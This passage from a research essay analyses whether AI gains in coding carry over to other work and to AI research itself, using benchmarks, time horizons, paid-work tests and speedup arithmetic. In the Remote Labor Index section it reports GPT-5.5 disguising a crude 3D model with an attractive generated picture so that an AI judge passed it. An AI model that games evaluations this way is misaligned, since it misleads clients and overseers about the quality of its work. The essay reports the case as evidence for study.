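However, the details fit the checking explanation less well. OpenAI's model found its ten arguments before translating them into Lean, so Lean checked the arguments but did not guide the search. Human mathematicians checked the May result, which came from a general-purpose model that OpenAI says it had not trained specifically for mathematics.

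Reflection AI's training offers one way to reconcile this. The company used mathematics questions with short numerical or symbolic answers, which a program compared with the correct ones. It threw out questions that asked for proofs because grading them would have needed a more sophisticated judge. If OpenAI trains its models in a similar way, they practiced on checkable answers and the skill carried over to proofs. A field might then need only *some* checkable work that resembles the rest, a condition accounting or law could meet much more easily.

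Lean's main contribution may be to make results easier to trust. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* explains that when OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems earlier in 2026, in a challenge called First Proof, correctness was hard to establish without experts. A Lean certificate removes most of the work of checking a proof, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a person must still confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. A certificate also doesn't explain why a result is true, as Yuen found with the Lean proof of one August result in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*.

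Cryptography, the study of codes, has the same gap between finding and checking. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking an answer takes a split second. Similarly, recovering a secret key shows that an attack works. One of OpenAI's ten August results was in lattice cryptography, which bases codes on hard problems about regular grids of points. That result is a theorem rather than a broken code, so Lean can check it like any other proof.

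### Were these fields chosen for attention and money?

A rival explanation is that AI companies got good at code and mathematics because they chose to work on them. In a talk (Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026), Karpathy attributed the uneven abilities of AI models to a mixture of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. For example, models improved sharply at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many people took this for a general advance, but Karpathy attributes much of it to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI had added. He also thinks AI companies have neglected some valuable tasks that a computer could check.

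When a result arrives also depends partly on when people try for it. After OpenAI announced its August results, people tried two publicly available models, Sol and Fable, on one of the ten problems, and both solved it. thezvi writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that often the only barrier was that nobody had asked. Knowing that a problem is solvable helps, so this doesn't show that the older models would have solved all ten.

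Mathematics doesn't fit the money half of the rival explanation well, because few customers pay for theorems. It fits the attention half better, because AI companies employ many people with mathematical training and a famous open problem makes a good demonstration. The 2026 proofs are therefore evidence against market size as the main cause, but we can't use them to tell whether checkability or AI researchers' interest mattered more. Data entry or payroll would be a better test, because a computer can check much of that work and it has little prestige.

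If the order in which kinds of work are automated depends on which ones AI companies focus on, forecasters should look at what those companies are training on now. Reflection AI's training tasks for office work came mostly from finance and insurance, health care and social assistance, and professional, scientific and technical services.

### Can training environments extend the method to other jobs?

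The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, think the method will extend to other occupations. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) propose first training the model on recordings or examples of professionals at work, so that it succeeds often enough to learn from rewards. Reinforcement learning would follow in simulated workplaces with realistic tools, colleagues and interruptions.

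Mechanize blames the weaknesses of existing agents on poor data, not on the learning method. It argues that training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980 would have failed for lack of data, and that AI companies in 2025 similarly lacked good enough work environments for training agents. Some simulated offices didn't even have a working search function in the messaging app. Mechanize stands to profit if AI companies accept this argument, because it sells work environments.

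The main objection is that someone has to grade the work. Erdil and colleagues concede that tests can't easily show whether code will be maintainable or whether an agent understood a customer's vague request. They suggest that software engineering could be among the first white-collar jobs to start being automated and among the last to be fully automated. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner asks where else computers can grade hard problems automatically, and how far gains in those areas will carry over to other areas.

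Reflection AI has since tried to grade office work. Each task has a manager's instructions, source documents and a weighted list of criteria, which an AI judge uses to grade the finished report or spreadsheet. Because a model can satisfy the list without doing the job well, the company also tests tasks with a second judge that assesses whether the document achieves its purpose. Disagreement between the judges exposes bad criteria. Only about 42% of the company's automatically generated office tasks passed an independent check.

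That makes Mechanize's plan look feasible but expensive, and the judges can grade only the work they are shown. A contract may look excellent until the parties have a dispute three years later, and developers can't wait that long to grade each of a hundred million reinforcement learning attempts.

Spillover could make up for some of this. Reflection AI gave its model no web-search training during the first 83% of its reinforcement learning. Yet between the 27% and 83% points, while the model trained on mathematics, science and code, its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9. BrowseComp answers are short and easy to check, so the gain is better evidence for spillover into similar research tasks than into drafting contracts.

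## Do gains in coding predict gains in other kinds of work?

AI models that do well on coding tests usually do well on other tests too. One general ability may explain all the scores, or AI companies may be training their models on everything at once. A sudden jump in coding would be good evidence of coming gains in legal or office work if the first explanation is right, but much weaker evidence if the second is.

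Models are also far better at some kinds of work than at others. They can finish programming tasks that take a person several days, but they struggle to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. If current trends hold, computer use lags programming by roughly 1.6 to 3.3 years. In tests based on paid work, models match professionals on most well-specified office tasks but on only about one in six freelance projects.

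### Do test scores rise together?

Epoch AI measured how similarly different benchmarks rank AI models, using a rank correlation where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

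This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizon results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A correlation across six years of steady improvement can't show whether an unusually large gain in coding comes with an unusually large gain in other work, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

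Epoch AI also combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using statistics that testing organizations developed to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates C, D and a together from the published scores.

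The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on Epoch AI's scale, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The units are arbitrary, because Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

One number can summarize dozens of benchmarks only if models that score well on one tend to score well on the others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible. This sum accounted for about half of the variation. It gave similar positive weights to tests of science, coding and mathematics, so Epoch AI calls it general capability.

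Most of the remainder looked like noise. In one further, borderline pattern, some models did well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five most extreme examples were all Claude models, so the pattern was named "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) similarly reports that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their general scores implied, and worse at mathematics, although the shortfall was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

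Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce almost the same scores. In a "deep" world, one ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so anything that raises it helps everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. The large sums AI companies spend on specialized training data also suggest a contingent world. There is some evidence for the deep world from Reflection AI, whose model got better at finding facts online while it trained on mathematics, science and code. The truth is probably a mixture, in which a jump in coding brings some gains elsewhere and the rest require separate spending.

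*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI suddenly becomes able to do narrow sets of tasks in ordinary jobs ("crashing waves") or improves gradually at many tasks ("rising tides"). Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations covering over 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's occupational database, and the results looked much more like a rising tide. All the tasks were text-based and ones a language model could plausibly attempt, so the study is better evidence about work like drafting letters than about work like laying out brochures.

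It is harder to compare how fast different fields improve. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for coding and mathematics, but it scales each to the level of the general index, so the indexes can't show whether one field is improving faster than the other.

The general index may also be weighted toward coding. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models would be expected to do well. Part of the acceleration could therefore come from a change in what the index measures, although Lewis calls the evidence for this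 far from conclusive.

### How far behind is computer use?

Time horizons allow comparisons across fields because they measure tasks by how long people take to do them. In 2025 METR extended its measurements beyond software and found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different horizons. It expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI gives early examples of short and long horizons. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the best AI systems scored a little over 40%, while people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds per task. At the same time, AI could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

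The gap is especially wide for visual computer use, in which a model looks at the screen and clicks and types as a person would. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that time horizons for this work are 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures but grow at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. If the headline horizon were five hours, the computer-use horizon would be three to seven and a half minutes.

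If the time horizons for coding and computer use grow at the same rate, computer use trails coding by a constant delay. A 40-fold gap is about 5.3 doublings, and a 100-fold gap is about 6.6. At two doublings a year, computer use would reach any given horizon 2.7 to 3.3 years after coding did. At METR's newer rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the delay would be 19 to 24 months.

The shorter estimate assumes that computer use has sped up along with coding. But METR measured the 3.6-month doubling time mostly on software tasks, so the time horizon for computer use may still be doubling only twice a year. Computer use would then take the full 2.7 to 3.3 years to reach coding's present level. The gap would also grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year, so computer use would follow coding to each later milestone after a longer delay.

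The calculation also treats an hour of computer use as equivalent to an hour of coding. Lewis doubts that anyone can measure capability on a scale with equal steps, which is necessary for measuring the rate of progress. Temperature has such a scale, since one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. A test score can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. The size of the steps in the Epoch index depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes. Lewis notes that in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, a straight line with cut-off ends fit the scores about as well.

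Time horizons have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured capability, that single upgrade would have added more capability than all previous AI research. Lewis suggests that the trend may be exponential partly because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them.

Much of this criticism doesn't affect the estimated delay, because the delay is measured in calendar time. Redrawing both trend lines on a different vertical scale wouldn't change the date when computer use reaches a five-hour horizon. But the comparison fails if human times mean different things in the two fields, and they may. Lewis cites METR's finding that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired professionals on tasks from METR's own code. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months at two doublings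 a year, which is at least half of the estimated delay. The estimate of 2.7 to 3.3 years is therefore much less precise than it looks.

Outside computer use, models across the field are also weaker at tasks that involve images and other media than at text-only tasks (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). If practice at coding does little to fix that weakness, gains in coding will carry over less to visual work. Small error rates also matter more in agents' work than on exams. An agent that misreads the screen on 2% of its steps, and never notices, would complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 13% of the time.

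### Tests based on paid work

OpenAI's GDPval covers 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. A typical task might be to prepare a price quote for a hospital supplier's customer or to answer a letter about a retirement plan. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabeled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional, and ranks the two pieces.

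In the first results, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score of 74%, winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%, according to Brand and Burnham.

Newer rankings mostly compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The points work like chess ratings, so a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. The top three models are nearly tied, but the ranking has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how they compare with professionals.

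The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. One asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features, and another for an arrangement of the song *Singing in the Rain*. The projects took freelancers an average of 29 hours, but a few very long ones raise that figure, and Scale AI says the median project took about 11.5 hours and cost about $200. Human evaluators judge, as a reasonable client would, whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

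When the test came out, the best agent managed this on 6 of 240 projects (2.5%). By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the gain may come from better conditions. Early agents had one hour per project and little relevant software, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized the work until it met that agent's standards. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other models.

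Skill at coding can also help directly with other work, as the agents on this test show. The Center for AI Safety ran the newest models inside Claude Code and Codex and added a tool for viewing the screen and clicking. These agents can write a short program to generate a 3D shape or edit a video, which avoids much of the clicking they do badly. Better coding probably raises scores on some design projects for that reason alone.

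Time horizons don't work on the Remote Labor Index. They rely on tasks getting harder for AI as they take people longer, but the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with project length. A professional can transcribe music quickly, but models still can't do it, while they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A delay measured in doublings of task length may therefore make sense for coding and visual computer use but not for remote work as a whole.

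Scores on different tests follow the same pattern. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests models on work typical of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Its tasks are the shortest of the three sets, yet models do much worse on them than on GDPval's. However, Mercor deliberately made the tasks hard for models and hid the relevant files among irrelevant ones.

| Test | Work | Average human time | Best score |
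|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design, video and audio | 29 hours | 15.8% (mid-2026) |

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and disguised its quality by submitting an attractive picture from an image generator. To catch this, the judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D file, which takes the same computer skills that the models lack. If AI improved at coding first because computers can check code, design work is still far from being automated.

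### Why high scores brought little economic change

GDPval scores passed 50% without a visible effect on the economy, and Brand and Burnham suggest several reasons in their review. Each GDPval task is a single request that comes with everything the model needs, whereas people at work have to find out what a client wants, search old files and keep the company's policies in mind. Confidential data was also removed from the tasks, which may have made them simpler. The grading may overstate the models' performance, since experts who compare two documents side by side could be judging how they look more than whether a customer could use them.

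People also still have to do some of the work. Axios reports that models completed GDPval tasks roughly a hundred times faster than the experts. Suppose an office worker spends an hour briefing the model on each seven-hour task and an hour checking the result, then redoes the 26% of tasks on which the model's work was worse than an expert's. The average task would take about 3.8 hours, so the worker would be less than twice as fast. If tasks like these made up half the job, the whole job would go about 1.3 times as fast. The example is pessimistic in assuming that the worker redoes those tasks in full, because the model's work may need only small corrections.

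Brand and Burnham expect models that score high on GDPval to change office jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. On this view, GDPval scores predict changes in how people work much better than they predict the disappearance of jobs.

### Three tasks from one real job

Epoch AI tried a less formal test in February 2026. One of its writers picked three tasks from the organization's work, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to do each one, and then forecast when agents would succeed on the first attempt.

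The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters, which would take a person familiar with the model several days. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the original's, and some features were missing. The writer gave a 10% chance of success by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027, assuming that METR's time horizon would be about one day by the end of 2026. The time horizon had reached 27 hours, or more than three working days, by November, so the forecast now looks too slow by its own logic.

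The second task was to write an article from data that the writer supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, Claude Opus 4.5's draft still had so many small errors that the writer would rather have started again. The writer found this task easier than the website but expected AI to take longer to master it, with a 50% chance by around the end of 2028. Good writing is hard to measure, and there is less money in it than in software. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. But the draft's worst problems were in data analysis, graphs and missing context about the writer's preferences, so better coding should help with writing too.

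The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch AI's website, about two hours of tedious work. Claude's browser extension couldn't reliably copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, moved the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

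The trial reflects one person's judgment of models that newer ones have replaced, but the publishing task is a useful check on the lag calculation. The writer put even odds on success by mid-2028. If the computer-use horizon was between 3 and 7.5 minutes in February 2026, it needs 4 to 5.3 doublings to reach two hours. At two doublings a year, it would get there between February and October 2028. This agrees with the forecast, but the writer had looked at the same trend, so the two estimates aren't fully independent. With a doubling every 3.6 months, it would get there between April and September 2027, about a year earlier.

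## How much of AI research would automated coding automate?

If coding takes up 40% of an AI researcher's time and automation cuts that to zero, the researcher finishes the same work in 60% of the time, which is 1.67 times as fast. The gain could be larger, because faster coding lets a team run experiments it would otherwise have skipped. It could be smaller, because people have to check the code and experiments need chips. The most detailed estimate, based on how much code Anthropic's staff merge, is that coding agents had made the company's researchers about 2.5 times as productive by mid-2026. AI research as a whole probably sped up by less, since it also depends on compute.

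### What AI researchers do

Epoch AI's interviews with eight researchers and engineers, which Owen (2024) reports in *Automation of AI R&D*, covered six areas of work: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Leaving out communication and study, the prospects for automation looked like this in 2024:

| Task | Example | Outlook in 2024 |
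|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder to automate |
| Detailed planning | Deciding which experiments come first | Unclear |
| Prototype engineering | Writing code to try a change to a model's design | Easier |
| Performance engineering | Making a system use less compute or memory | Unclear |
| Debugging | Reproducing an error and fixing it | Easier |
| Organizing large training runs | Allocating compute, tracing network faults | Unclear |
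| Monitoring training runs | Checking logs and resolving errors | Easier |
| Analyzing results | Deciding whether a result confirms the hypothesis | Harder |

Prototype engineering, performance engineering and debugging are coding. Running a large training job is partly coding and partly operations, since someone has to divide up the chips, notice when a run has gone wrong and find the faulty machine. Choosing directions and judging results involve hardly any code. High-level planning takes relatively little dedicated time but is crucial to a project's productivity, so counting working hours probably understates how much research depends on it.

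Two of the eight participants expected agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, which could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The optimists now look right about coding. The shared expectation that automation would center on implementation has also held up fairly well. For example, when METR had models design new AI evaluations in November 2026, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

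Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work down much more finely, into over sixty tasks in six categories. O\*NET is the US database of occupations and their tasks, and its entry for computer scientists is too vague to track automation. One listed task, for instance, is to analyze problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's "Run" category, by contrast, includes watching training runs and rescuing them, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the servers behind AI products stable. Much of this resembles production engineering, where AI has been less capable than in coding.

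Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. At 1, AI is occasionally useful for looking things up or polishing a write-up. At 2, it speeds up parts of a task that a person leads, and at 3 it does large parts under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI says the ratings are quite subjective.

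Anthropic adopted this scale in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and grouped them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge rated it on the scale. In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. It at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

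Outsiders can't tell how much of that 26% is coding. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that Anthropic weighted the categories by staff time but published only totals, not the task list or individual ratings. The figure also calls for caution because Claude graded its own contribution.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose coding is a share s of the work, measured in time before AI, and becomes u times faster. Work that took one hour now takes (1 − s) + s/u hours, so the whole speeds up by

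1 / ((1 − s) + s/u).

If coding is 40% of the work (s = 0.4) and becomes ten times faster (u = 10), an hour of work takes 0.64 hours, a speedup of 1.56. Making coding another ten times faster raises the speedup only to 1.66, and by Amdahl's law no improvement in coding can raise it past 1/0.6, or 1.67. If coding is half the work, roughly the median answer Kwa gets when asking people, the limit is 2.

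The formula leaves out the work that automation creates. If checking the AI's code takes a quarter as long as writing it used to, the ceiling for s = 0.4 falls from 1.67 to 1.43. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Many now build tools to keep track of agents instead.

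The formula also assumes that AI helps only with coding, whereas Anthropic's ratings suggest it helps somewhat with almost everything. Suppose AI makes the 26% of work it leads ten times faster, makes the next 64% twice as fast, and leaves the remaining 10% alone. The total speedup is 2.2 times, compared with 1.3 times if AI sped up only the 26%. Moderate help with most of the job can therefore speed it up more than near-total automation of a quarter of it.

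That calculation treats Anthropic's percentages as shares of the time people spent before AI. If they are shares of staff time in 2026, the same assumptions give a speedup of about 4, because staff now do in one hour of Claude-led work what used to take ten. The estimated speedup therefore depends about as much on the weights as on the ratings.

### More experiments instead of better ones

Amdahl's law also assumes that research always needs coding and judgment in the same proportions, but a team can use more coding and less judgment. Suppose a team wants to know which of forty ways of mixing training data works best. When code took a long time to write, a senior researcher might have thought hard and picked two to test. If writing code takes almost no time, the team can test all forty, and the extra experiments make up for some of the judgment the researcher would have used to choose.

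The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily running more experiments can make up for less thought in choosing and interpreting them. If σ is zero, extra experiments add nothing without a matching increase in that thought. The higher σ is, the better many mediocre experiments can replace a few excellent ones.

Economists usually write this as a production function with a constant σ:

Y = [s·C^ρ + (1 − s)·O^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

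Y is research output, C is the amount of coding and O is everything else, all relative to their levels before AI. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the coding term shrinks toward zero as C grows without limit. If the other inputs stay fixed, output then approaches

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

For s = 0.4, unlimited coding multiplies output by 1.67 when σ is 0.5 and by 7.7 when σ is 0.8. When σ is 1 or more, output can grow without limit.

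The 1.67 here matches the Amdahl figure only by coincidence. This calculation holds the amount of other work fixed, while under Amdahl's law researchers use the time they save to do more of everything. If researchers can shift their time between tasks, the ceiling rises to (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ)), which Tadepalli derives for a company that divides its people and chips optimally among tasks. Amdahl's law is the special case where σ is zero. The table shows how much output rises when coding is 40% of the work.

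| σ | Coding 10 times faster, saved time moved to other work | Unlimited coding, other work fixed | Unlimited coding, saved time moved to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 1 (no gain) | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 1.67 | 2.8 |
| 0.61 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 12.9 |

If coding becomes ten times faster, research becomes about twice as fast, and σ changes this only modestly. If coding takes almost no time, research could become less than twice as fast or more than ten times as fast, depending on σ.

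σ for the tasks of AI research is mostly guesswork. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, and allows a range of 0 to 0.83. Such values come largely from estimates of how easily whole economies replace workers with capital, which may have little to do with whether many quick experiments can replace a few clever ones.

### What eight times as much code implies

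Kwa reasons in the opposite direction, from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic to the speedup. Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half, that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, and that researchers divide their time optimally. Under these assumptions, if σ is 1, researchers' uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

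The uplift hardly depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, researchers do best to cut their coding time to 17% of the week when coding gets faster. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must be coding 23 times faster, and the time this frees raises their uplift to 2.75. If σ is 2, they spend 83% of their time coding but are only 4.8 times faster at it, and the uplift is 2.91.

This stability depends on the increase in output being close to eightfold. The two effects cancel almost exactly when output has risen about 7.4 times, but not at much larger increases. At the third-quarter figure of 45 times the 2024 average, Kwa's equations would give an uplift of about 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and about 12 if σ is 2. As output grows, even an accurate count of code will therefore become less useful for estimating the effect on research.

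The eightfold figure conflicts with the idea that judgment is a strict bottleneck. If σ were zero and coding had been half the work, researchers making the best use of their time could at most double the amount of code. Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5. Someone sure that judgment is the bottleneck could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff write a great deal of code that does little for research. Some of it probably goes into products such as Claude Code, which bring in money but don't directly improve the next model.

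Kwa's basic estimate of the uplift, 2.83, falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than important code, and to between 1.84 and 2.08 if AI's code is also 1.83 times as wordy as people's. But even a 1.3-fold speedup on everything besides coding would raise the basic estimate to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, thinks a twofold uplift is plausible but that Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. Rush suggests that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of only about 1.6.

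Surveys don't settle the question, because respondents may mean different things by uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported, calls for surveys, ideally run by a third party, of employees who understand exactly what each notion of uplift means.

Faster researchers also don't speed up AI progress by the same factor. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speedup of AI R&D equals the labor speedup to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth factor of compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a labor speedup of 2.83 times makes AI R&D 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed of AI R&D takes a labor speedup of about 3.5 times. These numbers are therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come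 close to doubling the company's pace of progress.

### Is compute the limit?

In the example of the forty data mixes, the forty training runs would still cost money even if the code were free. AI companies spend heavily on such runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

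Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers and compute can replace each other. This is a different σ from the one between coding and other research work. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how the companies responded as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. If companies buy far more compute per researcher when the relative price of compute falls, the two are substitutes.

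Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same data, depending on how they measured compute. When they counted raw compute, σ (the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute) was 2.58, which means that the two replace each other easily. But frontier models kept growing, so a company that tests ideas near full scale needs more and more compute per experiment. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, σ was about zero, which means that the two hardly replace each other. By this measure, compute had become more expensive relative to researchers, because the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages.

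The answer depends mainly on how well small experiments predict results in large models. If a method that works in a model a thousandth of the size nearly always works at full scale, a company with plenty of ideas and code can learn a lot with few chips. If such methods often fail at full scale, the company also has to pay for large runs. AI could reduce the need for those runs by becoming better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests, a possibility that Whitfill and Wu leave out of their estimate.

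The data are also thin, with 27 yearly observations in all. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. If the true fraction changed over time, that could make both estimates wrong, especially the one based on experiments, though a different constant fraction wouldn't matter. The more recent 90% estimate for OpenAI suggests a ratio of research to training compute of nine to one instead of one to three, although the sources may divide compute differently.

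Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 results inconclusive. In a summary published by METR (2026), two of them say that the evidence for any particular bottleneck, including experiments, isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. They assume that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to AI research have both been tripling every year, so tripling the inputs triples efficiency. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which takes a gain of about 15% per point. Based on engineers' reported uplift, they estimate that the gain has been about 9%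 per point since coding agents appeared, enough to nearly double research effort but not to triple it. They think the gain per point has been rising lately.

Running the AI researchers takes compute too. In Tadepalli's model, a company's research capacity is at most the combined labor of its people and AI systems, and the AI labor depends on the number of chips and how efficiently the models use them. If models learn to do more tasks but don't use chips more efficiently, the same chips have to cover more work. In simulations, slow gains in efficiency were a tighter limit than slow gains in capability 80% of the time. Progress was self-reinforcing in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability.

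Agents appear to be using a growing share of compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, it's hard to tell whether agents now crowd out experiments or still use very little.

Tadepalli's estimate of capability relies directly on coding as a leading indicator. It assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones, and it takes the mix of task lengths from METR's test suite. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do.

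But a research task's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. Choosing which of two experiments to run may take a senior researcher twenty minutes, and under Tadepalli's model, it would count as automated long before a three-day programming job. In Owen's interviews, though, planning took little time but looked hardest to automate. If that is right, a longer time horizon mostly shows that AI can do more of the coding, and Tadepalli's model overstates how much of research is automated.

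### Four predictions from the CSET workshop

Participants at CSET's workshop often talked past one another because they pictured the process differently. CSET describes four versions:

- **Explosion:** AI takes over a growing share of research and raises productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then 10-fold, 100-fold and more, overcoming each bottleneck as it appears.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over a growing share, but each round of research yields too little to fund the next, and progress levels off.
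- **Amdahl's law:** AI automates coding and running experiments but not, for example, devising whole research programs, so the remaining human tasks set the pace.
- **Expanding pie:** Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution that AI can't yet make, so people stay central even if research moves very fast.

The workshop reached the discouraging conclusion that evidence may not settle the dispute in advance. If skeptics point out that models struggle with a mouse and keyboard, optimists can reply that better software tools will soon fix this. Skeptics can likewise discount the rising share of automated tasks by arguing that those tasks are unusually easy to specify and check. That argument is stronger for coding than for most work, because being easy to check is probably one of the main reasons AI learned to code first.

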